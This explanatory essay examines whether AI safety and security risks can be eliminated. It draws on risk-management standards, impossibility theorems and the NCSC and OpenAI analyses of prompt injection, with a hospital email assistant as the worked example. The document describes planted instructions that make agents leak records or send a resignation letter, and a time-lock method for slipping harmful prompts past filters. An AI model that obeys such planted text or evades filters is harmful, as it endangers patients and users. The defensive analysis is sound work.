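# Can the safety and security risks of AI be eliminated? Managing the risk that remains, in national security and healthcare

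## What it means to eliminate a risk, and what residual risk is

AI risk management means finding out how an AI system could cause harm, making that harm less likely or less severe, and deciding whether to accept the risk that remains. It borrows most of its vocabulary from older fields such as machinery, medical devices, aviation and nuclear power. Some harms come from error, as when a chatbot gives a patient wrong advice about a medicine. Others come from people who attack or misuse a system, as when a thief gets it to reveal confidential files. Hospitals, armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI in work where one failure can cost lives, so it matters to them whether these risks can be eliminated or only reduced.

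Official guidance usually says that nobody can eliminate all the risks of AI. In *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can backfire, because some failures will happen anyway and the attempt wastes scarce resources. But NIST adds that if a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, development and deployment should stop, in a safe manner, until people can manage the risk sufficiently, even though they cannot reduce it to zero.

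### The vocabulary

Many safety standards take their terms from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers usually call Guide 51. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, wrote it for the committees that draft standards for products as different as lifts and medical devices. It is still in use; IEC (2026) supplemented it with a guide on people and machines working together.

Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For software that suggests drug doses to doctors, the hazard is that it may suggest a wrong dose. The probability that a patient is harmed depends on how often doctors ask it for doses (the exposure), how often it gets one wrong (the hazardous event), and how often a pharmacist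 or nurse catches the mistake in time (the chance to avoid or limit the harm). Severity depends on the drug, since ten times the right dose of morphine is far more dangerous than ten times the right dose of vitamin C. A measure that changes one of these factors may leave the others unchanged.

This notion of harm is a little narrow for software. The theft of a psychiatric record causes no physical injury or property damage, yet most people would call it a harm, and NIST counts threats to civil liberties and rights among the negative impacts of AI. "Risk" also has a rival meaning. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk in organisations, treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as injuries. They give Guide 51 priority where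 human life is at stake. That seems right, because otherwise a general who talks about the risk of adopting AI too slowly and a surgeon who talks about the risk of a wrong dose would mean different things by "risk".

ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk, or acceptable risk, is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the probability or severity of a harm, and residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. By these definitions, an engineer can call a machine safe even though it will occasionally injure someone. Buyers may take "safety" as a promise that nothing can go wrong, so ISO/IEC advise standards writers to avoid the word as a label where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

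The definition is stricter than it may look, because somebody has to determine that the remaining risk is tolerable, and ISO/IEC call for a review of the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes a further improvement affordable. A residual risk that was acceptable two years ago can become unacceptable because a cheap fix is now available. ISO/IEC also state, without an argument, that all products and systems include hazards and therefore some residual risk. That needs no argument for a machine with a blade, but it deserves a closer look for software, where programmers can sometimes prove that a particular fault cannot occur.

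A risk owner is the named person or body that accepts a residual risk and answers for it. Guide 51 has no term for this role. Organisations often keep a risk register, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes as a record of all risks with their priorities, owners and mitigation plans. The owner is often not the one who bears the risk. For example, a hospital board may accept a risk that only patients face. NIST notes that residual risk directly affects users and the individuals and communities around them.

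*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attack. It gives the example of a sender who adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the receiver can tell if random noise has garbled the text. A forger can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so stopping him takes a secret key. Similarly, an AI model that errs once in a thousand ordinary cases may err every time for someone who deliberately looks for cases where it fails. Usage is not settled, and Bengio and colleagues count protection against malicious misuse as part of safety. The distinction by intent is more useful in a hospital or an army, where the remedy depends on whether there is an opponent. One kind of failure can still cause the other; for example, a hacker who takes over a self-driving car can crash it.

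### Design first, warnings last

ISO/IEC set a fixed order for reducing a risk. Designers first change the product itself to remove or reduce the hazard, which is called "inherently safe design". Where that cannot reasonably do enough, they add guards and protective devices, along with extra measures such as an emergency stop. They rely on information for users only for the risk that still remains. This information includes warnings, instructions and any training requirements.

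Removing a hazard gives more lasting protection than adding a guard or a warning. A blade that is not there cannot cut anyone, whereas a guard can break or an impatient worker can take it off. A warning leaves the hazard as large as before, and it works only if people read it, remember it and act on it every time, including at the end of a night shift. ISO/IEC therefore rule out information as a substitute for design and guards. Suppliers cannot excuse themselves by blaming customers, because designers have to allow for predictable human behaviour, including misuse that the supplier never intended. Needless warnings also reduce the value of those that matter.

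Awareness training for people who use AI also has to counter automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages this bias.

*Article 9* of the EU's AI Act makes the same order a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Developers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control the risks they cannot eliminate, and then give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that deploy the system. Both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

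Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) give another argument for design in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper about safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They argue that aerospace systems are safe to deploy because engineers made certain decisions throughout development, not because the planes didn't crash in tests. In their view, much of the writing on safety cases for advanced AI relies too heavily on the developer's failure to find problems at the end of development.

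The design of a language model is harder to change, though. The model writes one fragment of a word at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment from the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on a vast set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts using a very large number of examples. Nobody wrote code for what to do when a patient's letter mentions chest pain, so there is no line of code to correct.

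Ziosi and colleagues consider the choice of training data the closest thing to inherently safe design. For example, if developers leave out texts on making chemical weapons, the model may never acquire that knowledge. Emerging evidence suggests that filtering can robustly keep a model from learning complex scientific and engineering subjects, but not from picking up simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Methods that try to remove a capability after training suppress it in most situations, but determined users can bring it back. Ziosi and colleagues rank measures on the surrounding system lower. That ranking suits a company that builds models. A hospital that buys one cannot change the training data, but it does decide what to connect the model to, and leaving out a connection is also inherently safe design.

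### Three claims in one word

Someone who says that AI risk can or cannot be eliminated may have any of these claims in mind:

- A hazard disappears if nobody uses the system, or if the system lacks the function that creates the hazard.
- Design can make one particular kind of failure impossible.
- Developers can make a general-purpose system, in open use, free of all serious risk.

Leaving an AI system unused removes its hazards but does not necessarily lower the total risk to patients. A ward without a dosing chatbot has no chatbot dosing errors, but it still has the errors of people working without one. This is why NIST wants some baseline of human performance for AI that replaces or assists human work.

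Engineers routinely design systems so that a particular failure cannot happen. Suppose a prescribing program uses conventional code, which the language model cannot alter, to refuse every morphine order above a fixed ceiling. Then an order above the ceiling cannot go through, whatever the model writes. The guarantee can be this strong because it covers only that one failure. A dose that is below the ceiling but wrong for a frail patient still goes through. The guarantee also assumes that the code is correct and that no one can enter the order by another route.

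The dispute is about general-purpose systems in open use, which accept almost any input and serve purposes their developers may never have thought of. Bengio and colleagues call these settings open-ended domains, and note that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every possible use. They judge that current techniques lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require, and that safeguards will likely fail to prevent some incidents. This judgement, by over 100 experts, rests on evidence published before December 2025 and concerns the methods of that time. It does not prove that better methods are impossible, and it is consistent with expecting the remaining risk to fall close to zero one day.

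It is easy to confuse eliminating one failure with eliminating all risk. An engineer shows that one failure cannot happen, and the company advertises the whole product as safe. Or a vendor that could have prevented a failure cheaply explains that risk can never be zero, which may well be true of open use but does not justify leaving that failure possible.

### An assistant that reads the hospital's email

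Suppose an outpatient department installs an assistant built on a language model. It reads incoming email from patients, family doctors and suppliers, opens the patient's record, writes a reply and sends it. It is an agent because it acts through tools, here the mail program and the records system. Sending can go wrong in at least two ways. The assistant may send a patient named Maria Lopez the test results of another patient with the same name. Or a stranger may send an email that includes a line telling the assistant to forward fifty discharge letters to an outside address, and the assistant may comply. This second case is a prompt injection, in which an AI system follows an instruction planted in material it reads. Lin and colleagues class prompt injection as a security threat.

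The department now removes the assistant's ability to send email. This counts as design only if the restriction is enforced outside the model, by a mail server that gives the assistant no permission to send. An instruction not to send email would leave the ability in place. The department also has to block other ways for data to leave, such as a web browser, because an assistant that can open web addresses can include patient data in an address. The assistant then cannot by itself deliver a discharge letter to a stranger, whether by mistake or on an attacker's orders. The probability of that one failure is zero as long as the permissions hold.

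A good deal of risk remains, because the assistant still reads whatever strangers write and still opens records. It may draft a reply to the wrong Maria Lopez, and the clerk who now sends the drafts may not notice the mistake on the hundredth one of the day. It may invent a clinic time (a hallucination, or false statement that a language model presents as fact). Planted text may still cause it to put a false telephone number in a draft or file an urgent referral as routine. The misfiled referral can harm the patient by delaying care, even if no message is sent. Warning staff about planted text helps little, because the text may be in an attachment or in white letters on a white page, while the clerk sees a clean summary.

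The drawback of having a clerk check and send each draft is mostly the staff time it takes. If 200 messages arrive in a day and each draft takes one minute, that is three hours and twenty minutes a day that the assistant was supposed to save. A patient who writes on Friday night may also hear nothing until Monday. If the clerks save time by approving drafts unread, much of the risk remains, and the department still doesn't send replies at the weekend.

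Other cuts trade differently:

| Change to the assistant | Failure it rules out | What can still go wrong | What the department loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It sends only standard messages without free text, and only to addresses already on file | Records going to an address that an outsider supplies | A standard message to the wrong patient | Replies to individual questions |
| It cannot open records | Disclosure of records through the assistant | Wrong advice, misfiled referrals | Any answer that depends on the patient's history |
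| It reads no mail from outside the hospital | Planted text arriving directly from outside | Planted text in mail that a colleague forwards | Most of the job |
| The department switches it off | Every failure of the assistant | Errors and delays by staff who handle the mail by hand | The assistant |

Starting with design does not determine which of these to choose. A department that mostly moves appointments could give up access to records and lose little. A department that answers questions about chemotherapy could not, so a named risk owner, perhaps the medical director, has to decide on behalf of the patients who bear the risk whether the remaining chance of a misfiled urgent message is acceptable.

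## Looking for a guarantee: what mathematical proofs rule out and what they allow

ISO/IEC give no argument for their statement that every product carries some residual risk. Several researchers have tried to supply one for AI through impossibility theorems, which prove that nobody can solve a given problem under given conditions. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list more than forty such results, a few without rigorous proof, and conclude that the limits of deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. They also find that certain theorems are very specific or have implicit assumptions that limit their use. Anyone who buys a system for a hospital or an army therefore has to check whether a theorem's conditions hold for that system.

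### No checker for all programs

Nobody can write a program that reads the code of any AI system and always determines correctly whether the system could ever order an attack on friendly troops. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician H. G. Rice published in 1953.

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does, meaning which output it gives for each input, and not how its code is written. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By the theorem, for any non-trivial property of this kind, no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program has it.

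The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. For any program M and input w, one can write a new program that runs M on w, discards the result and then orders the attack. The new program orders the attack if and only if M stops on w. If the ministry had its checker, it could therefore check the new program to find out whether M stops on w, which contradicts Turing's result.

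*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI and shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible model, whether its outputs meet a non-trivial standard of alignment. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that in any formal framework rich enough to reason about an AGI system, some true statements about the system's safety have no proof.

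Both arguments still allow many guarantees. Gödel's theorem shows that some true statements have no proof, but the statement a hospital needs to prove may well have one. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the code itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can decide by counting. Similarly, an administrator can look up whether a mail server gives an assistant permission to send, without having to predict what the assistant will write.

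The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes reaches no verdict. Compilers for many programming languages already work this way. They reject any program that they cannot show to be free of certain errors, including some that would have run correctly. A ministry that accepts only systems that pass such a check gets a guarantee for those systems, but also turns away some safe ones.

Rice's theorem is about programs that can use unlimited memory. A language model with a fixed limit on the length of its input and output is finite, so in principle somebody could check it by trying every input. In practice, that would take far too much computation. With 100,000 possible word fragments and a limit of 1,000 fragments, there are 10^5,000 inputs of full length, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms.

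Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build the guarantee into the architecture instead of trying to establish it afterwards for whatever model they have. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is more pessimistic about general systems, but it concedes that worst-case results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. It doubts that one general procedure could certify alignment across open-ended uses. That also seems to be the right reading of Rice's theorem.

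### A filter with less computing power than the model

If nobody can check the model in advance, a developer might add a filter that blocks dangerous prompts before they reach it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a filter can fail when it has much less computing power than the model.

Let G be any source of innocent prompts that produces a great many different ones. Then there exist a model M′ and a source G′ of harmful prompts, about as fast as G, such that no filter F that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell the two sources apart. In symbols,

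Pr[F accepts a prompt from G] ≈ Pr[F accepts a prompt from G′].

A filter that lets nearly all innocent prompts through will then let nearly all of these harmful ones through as well.

The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, a kind of encryption that is quick to create but takes a long, fixed amount of computation to open. One version requires squaring a number repeatedly, and nobody knows how to skip steps or split the work among many computers. The attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, and M′ runs long enough to solve it and follow the instruction. The filter must decide before it could solve the puzzle, and it can't distinguish the puzzle from other text. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

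Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have later led to real thefts, such as the 2016 attack on contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which cost over 60 million dollars. This is a good reason not to rely solely on a filter that uses little compute, but it does not show that a given commercial model solves time-lock puzzles, or how often a given filter fails.

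An organisation can also design its system so that the theorem's conditions don't hold. It could use a filter that computes for as long as the model does, though Ball and colleagues object that this raises the questions of who aligns the filter and why the untrusted model is needed at all. It could also restrict the prompts. The theorem requires a large variety of innocent prompts among which a harmful one can be hidden, and an information terminal that accepts only twenty fixed questions does not meet that condition. And if the surrounding system gives the model no means of doing a particular harm, a prompt that gets past the filter cannot cause that harm.

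### Training that makes an output rarer but not impossible

Developers usually train a language model further so that it refuses dangerous requests. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that such training often lowers the probability of a harmful answer without bringing it to zero. They call training "support-preserving" if every answer that was possible before it remains possible afterwards. With P for the model before this training and P′ for the model after it, the condition is

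P(y | x) > 0 ⇒ P′(y | x) > 0

for every prompt x and every answer y. They then add a filter that may query the model at most q times per prompt before it selects an answer. If some prompts can still produce a harmful answer, they claim, there is a constant c_q > 0 such that the rate of harmful answers is at least c_q for every filter of this kind. They support the claim with proof sketches.

The claim is too broad. A filter that ignores the model and always returns "I cannot help with that" stays within its query budget and has a harmful rate of zero. The floor on the harmful rate appears only if the filter must return one of the model's answers or fails to recognise some harmful ones.

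Even then, c_q can be tiny. Suppose one answer in ten is harmful, and a filter recognises harm perfectly. The filter draws 16 independent answers and passes on a harmless one if it finds any. It fails only when all 16 are harmful, with probability 0.1^16, or one in ten quadrillion. Real filters make mistakes, and those mistakes will usually matter far more than this theoretical minimum.

Dutt and colleagues also measured how much harmful output real filters let through. They gave models adversarial prompts, many of them about cyberattacks, and allowed the filters 1, 4, 16 or 64 queries. With one type of filter, the share of answers labelled harmful for a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters fell from 42% at one query to 28% at 16 and 26% at 64. For a Nemotron model with 120 billion parameters, it fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%. They describe this as a plateau above zero, although going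 from 16 to 64 queries still cut the larger model's share by a quarter. The filters in these runs mostly relied on keywords and other surface features. The researchers also labelled the answers by keyword, without human judges, so some of the remaining 9% may be harmless answers that contain suspicious words.

These rates would still be far too high for an open system under attack. But Dutt and colleagues do not call them definitive lower bounds or claim that alignment is impossible. They suggest changing what a model can represent, which fits the earlier evidence that filtering training data can keep some knowledge out of a model altogether.

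### Facts that the training data mention only once

Whether a positive probability matters depends on its size. Kalai and Vempala (2023) make this point about hallucination in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. A model that gives every string of text some positive probability will occasionally state a falsehood, so they set out to calculate how often it must.

Their theorem is about arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which he forecasts a 30% chance. Similarly, a language model is calibrated in their sense if the pieces of information it produces with a given probability appear about that often in real text. They also assume that the training data contains no errors and at most one fact per document, that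 the model is given no prompt, and that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true.

Any training set will lack some true facts. To estimate how much future text will state such facts, Kalai and Vempala use the Good-Turing estimate, an old statistical rule based on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training set. If 20% of them do, roughly 20% of new text will state facts that the training set lacks. A calibrated model matches this rate, so about 20% of its output consists of statements absent from its training set. The model has no basis for separating the true ones from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

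For n training documents, with MF for the share of facts that appear exactly once, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n,

and it holds for at least 99% of training sets. Suppose a million documents contain 200,000 facts that appear only once, so MF is 0.20. Let the miscalibration be 0.01, and let there be ten million possible falsehoods for each fact. The last two terms are then 0.00003 and 0.007, and the bound comes to about 0.183. At least 18% of what this model states about such matters is false, even though it learned from perfect data. If the miscalibration were 0.20 instead, the right-hand side would fall below zero and the bound would exclude nothing.

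Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Their argument gives no reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent references to articles that appear many times in the training data. They also know of no clear statistical reason why a model must add falsehoods when it summarises a document, because software that can check the summary against the source can remove them. This matters for hospitals because an assistant can look up arbitrary facts that no training set contains, such as a patient's latest potassium value, in the patient's record.

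A later paper, *Innovation* (2026), points out that one version of the bound no longer sets a meaningful minimum once the training data are large enough, and derives other lower bounds to complement it. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that a model hallucinated less when it was deliberately miscalibrated to concentrate on facts it had learned well.

### A model that may say "I don't know"

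In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the bound to models that answer prompts and may decline to answer. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. This stage tends to produce calibrated models, because a model that was systematically too confident or too cautious could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities.

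"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Its counterexample is a program with a database of answers and a calculator. The program gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything outside its fixed list of questions and well-formed sums, so it never hallucinates. This refutes the claim that every language model must hallucinate. But the program is far from a general-purpose assistant, and the example leaves open how much a model can usefully answer while keeping its error rate near zero.

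They argue that models keep guessing after later training partly because of how developers score them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 9 points when t = 0.9. At that threshold, a model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering and should abstain, while a model that is 95% sure would average 0.5 points and should answer.

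OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how much abstention can change, with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | No answer | Correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The more cautious model made about a third as many errors as the other, and its share of correct answers was only two percentage points lower. But it still got more than half of the 48% of questions it answered wrong, so it would need to abstain far more often to be suitable for a hospital ward.

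*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the paper, tests a simple remedy on four frontier models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 questions twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. A nurse who needs a maximum dose during a night shift may lose time if the assistant abstains, although that is usually better than getting a confident wrong number. Abstention is safe only if she can quickly reach someone who knows the dose.

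### Can AI be safety-critical?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) concludes that no system can be both AI and safety-critical, a much stronger claim than any of these theorems support. Yao defines safety-critical engineering as depending on a list of every way a system can fail, and machine learning as what people use when they cannot list all the rules. Yao argues from these definitions that nobody can list all the ways an AI system can fail, and adds five groups of theorems in support. The paper is a single-author manuscript from June 2025 that lists no journal or conference, and it describes a check of its core theorems in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, as still in progress.

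The opening argument depends on confusing a list of causes with a list of harmful outcomes. A language model could propose a lethal morphine dose for more reasons than anyone could list, but a designer can set a dose ceiling without knowing them all. The designer may overlook other harmful outcomes, but so may the designer of a conventional machine.

Yao's theorem on verification is mathematically more substantial. It shows that checking the safety of a policy (a rule that maps inputs to actions) is coNP-complete, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the number m of input bits. Yao applies the theorem to an error tolerance of one in a billion, which the paper treats as essential, but the proof creates no real obstacle at that tolerance. It covers only tolerances below 2^−m. For 30 or more input bits, 2^−m is smaller than one in a billion, so the theorem doesn't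 apply. For 29 bits or fewer, there are at most 537 million inputs, and a computer can try them all.

Yao also calculates that only one in 2^(2^m) policies is safe, where m is the number of yes-or-no inputs. This assumes that exactly one policy is safe. Ten inputs give 1,024 combinations, and if only five of those are dangerous and require the answer "no", while either answer is safe for the rest, then one policy in 32 is safe. Developers also do not pick policies at random, so they may find a safe one even if safe policies are rare. Students regularly write programs that sort a list correctly, although such programs are extremely rare among all possible programs.

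Another theorem is supposed to show that safe networks have measure zero, meaning that a randomly chosen network has zero probability of being safe. Yao's proof starts with a safe network and changes its weights slightly so that its safety margin shrinks. But the proof also treats the margin as a continuous function of the weights. If a network's margin is above the required minimum, every sufficiently small change therefore leaves it above the minimum, so all nearby networks are safe too and the safe set has positive measure. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold, which also suggests that the safe set doesn't have measure zero. The paper's argument that training will almost never find a safe network relies on the same measure-zero claim.

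Parts of the paper are correct. For any finite set of tests, there is a policy that passes them all and fails on some other input, which agrees with the case Feakins and colleagues make against relying on tests at the end of development. Yao is also right that a low average error rate offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the inputs that cause errors. And nobody has a complete specification of "don't manipulate humans". But one of Yao's three proposals is to limit a system's capability so that formal guarantees become feasible. If such a limited system still counts as AI, the set of safety-critical AI systems is not empty.

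### Proving something about a restricted design

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out how developers might obtain such guarantees. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

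For an AI system that controls a morphine pump after surgery, the specification might require that the concentration of morphine in the patient's blood never exceeds a set limit. The world model would be equations for how quickly a patient of a given weight and kidney function clears the drug. The verifier would check a proof that the concentration stays within the limit whatever the system decides, or calculate an upper bound on the probability that it exceeds the limit. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the verifier may reject any controller for which it cannot find a proof.

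The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. The patient may have taken opioid tablets from home, or a clerk may have entered her weight in pounds instead of kilograms. She could then stop breathing even though the proof about the equations remains valid. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible, though they do not require a complete model of the world. For the pump, the designers could assume that every patient clears morphine as slowly as the slowest patient on record. That would protect against variation they know about, but it would leave most patients in more pain and would not protect against the tablets if nobody had thought of them.

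This objection is much weaker for a morphine pump than for a general assistant, because pharmacologists can measure how the body clears morphine. For an assistant that answers strangers' letters, the world model would have to predict what people do after reading its replies, and the specification would have to define a harmful reply. So the method is most useful where the task is narrow and the relevant science is good.

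Larger systems are also harder to verify. Engineers have used model checking, which explores the states that a system can reach, on hardware and software for decades. Each additional bit of memory can double the number of states, so the method becomes too slow for large systems. Yao cites Reluplex, a 2017 method for verifying neural networks, as promising for specific, bounded problems. It is often easier to leave the network unverified and prove something about the code around it. If a prescribing program accepts doses from 0 to 100 milligrams in steps of 0.1 milligrams, there are 1,001 possible doses, and a computer can test the ceiling rule on all of them in less than a second. Some defenses against prompt injection also put the guarantee outside the model.

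The theorems rule out only a universal guarantee, so they allow for a very low risk in a bounded use. Suppose an assistant makes a serious mistake in one message out of a million. An outpatient department that handles 200 messages a day would expect one such mistake in about fourteen years, while a company that runs the same assistant on a hundred million messages a day would expect a hundred every day. The department could reasonably accept that rate if it had good evidence for it, but the theorems can't provide that evidence. To find out whether the true rate is one in a million or one in a thousand, the department would need to test the assistant on the kind of messages the department receives, including those from people who want the assistant to fail.

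## Looking for a fix: prompt injection and attackers who adapt

Prompt injection, named in 2022, threatens any assistant that reads outside text, such as an email to a hospital, a supplier's web page or a calendar invitation. In December 2025, a British government agency and one of the largest AI developers both wrote that it may never be fully fixed. They based this on how language models process text and on the experience of people who have tried to defend these models, not on a mathematical proof.

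### Why programmers could fix SQL injection

SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a clinic's website asks for a patient's surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into a command that looks up that name. A visitor who types SQL instead of a surname can change the command, and the database may return every record it holds. This attack, called SQL injection, has troubled websites for nearly 30 years.

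The remedy is called a parameterised query. The program sends the database a complete command with an empty slot for the surname, so the structure of the command no longer depends on what the visitor types. The surname goes into the slot only as a value. If the visitor types SQL, the database treats it as a surname and finds no matching patient. The programmer doesn't have to recognise malicious input.

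In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why a language model has no such slot. The model receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's email as one sequence of word fragments and computes the next fragment from all of them. Developers can put tags around the email and train the model to ignore instructions between the tags. But the tags are only more fragments in the same sequence, so they reduce the chance that the model follows planted text but don't eliminate it.

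The missing slot is only part of the difficulty, because a hospital wants its assistant to act on some of what strangers write. A patient may email the department to move her appointment to Thursday and have the letter sent to her new address. An assistant that ignored every request in an email would be useless, whereas a database never has to follow instructions entered as a surname. Even a model that could perfectly separate the hospital's words from the patient's would still have to judge which requests to follow, because a thief could also ask for a change of address.

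David C, writing about current models, is not entirely consistent about how sure he is. He says in one place that prompt injection "may never" go away in the way SQL injection can, and in another that it "cannot be fully mitigated". He also fears that organisations are now building language models into most of their software before protecting it, as happened with SQL. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when most websites already depended on SQL and few had protected themselves, and safer defaults became common only after a decade of break-ins.

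### A residual risk, according to the NCSC

David C advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can remove. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program whose special permissions an outsider exploits by tricking it. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to all the model's tools.

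He wants conventional code outside the model to restrict what the system can do, because some malicious text will always reach the model. He also recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

A stranger who writes to the department may ask for an appointment but has no right to see Maria Lopez's record, so under this rule the outpatient assistant could no longer open her record while reading his email. When Ms Lopez writes, the assistant could open her record and nobody else's. This works only if the hospital can tell that the message really comes from her. An email address is weak evidence, and a message sent through a patient portal that requires a login would be better.

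The NCSC also advises that developers, security teams and risk owners should all know that the risk remains. Marking outside text as data makes attacks harder, but a list of forbidden phrases does little because attackers can always rephrase. Organisations should log the model's inputs, outputs and attempted actions, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may reveal the attack. They should also be wary of any product whose sellers claim it can "stop" prompt injection.

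David C adds that a language model may not be a good choice for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. If a hospital cannot accept any chance that a stranger's email will lead a model to cause a certain harm, the permanence of prompt injection is a reason not to give the model the means to cause it.

### OpenAI's comparison with scams

OpenAI reached a similar view two weeks later about ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with an agent mode, in which a model reads pages and clicks and types for the user. The company wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

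OpenAI tries to find attacks before criminals do. It trained a language model to attack its agent, with a simulation for testing each attack and access to the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. OpenAI then retrained the agent on the attacks that worked. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI also asks users to stay logged out of websites when possible, check the agent's confirmation requests carefully and give it narrow instructions.

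The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams misleading. Scams exploit inattention and trust, and people can learn to be more careful, but users cannot repair the technical flaw in the model that prompt injection exploits. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for tricks because people do.

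OpenAI has apparently not replied to this criticism directly. Its post contains a partial answer, since most of it describes OpenAI's own work and the advice to users is a short list at the end. The comparison is also accurate in one respect, because scammers and injection attackers both change their methods when the old ones stop working.

But the critics are right about confirmation requests. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. The objection is stronger in a hospital, where the patient whose record leaks neither chose the agent nor approved its actions.

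Some specialists doubt that OpenAI's remedy can work. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, who thinks such testing catches obvious failures but does not change "the underlying dynamic". *PACE* (2026), a paper on restricting what agents may do, cites research reporting that published defences have failed against attackers who adapt to them.

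An experiment with a much smaller model suggests one reason retraining can disappoint. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) reports that researchers in Canada, China and Sweden ran two automated attackers against the same model and retrained one copy on each attacker's successes. They then tested both copies with three new attacks on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. At worst, the copy trained on 7,132 successful attacks failed on 19 of the 40 tasks, while the copy trained on 4,282 failed on 11.

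The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they ran. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in different words. So the number of attacks a vendor has trained against is a poor guide to how its agent will cope with a new one. OpenAI says its attacker found strategies that human testers had missed, so it may do better.

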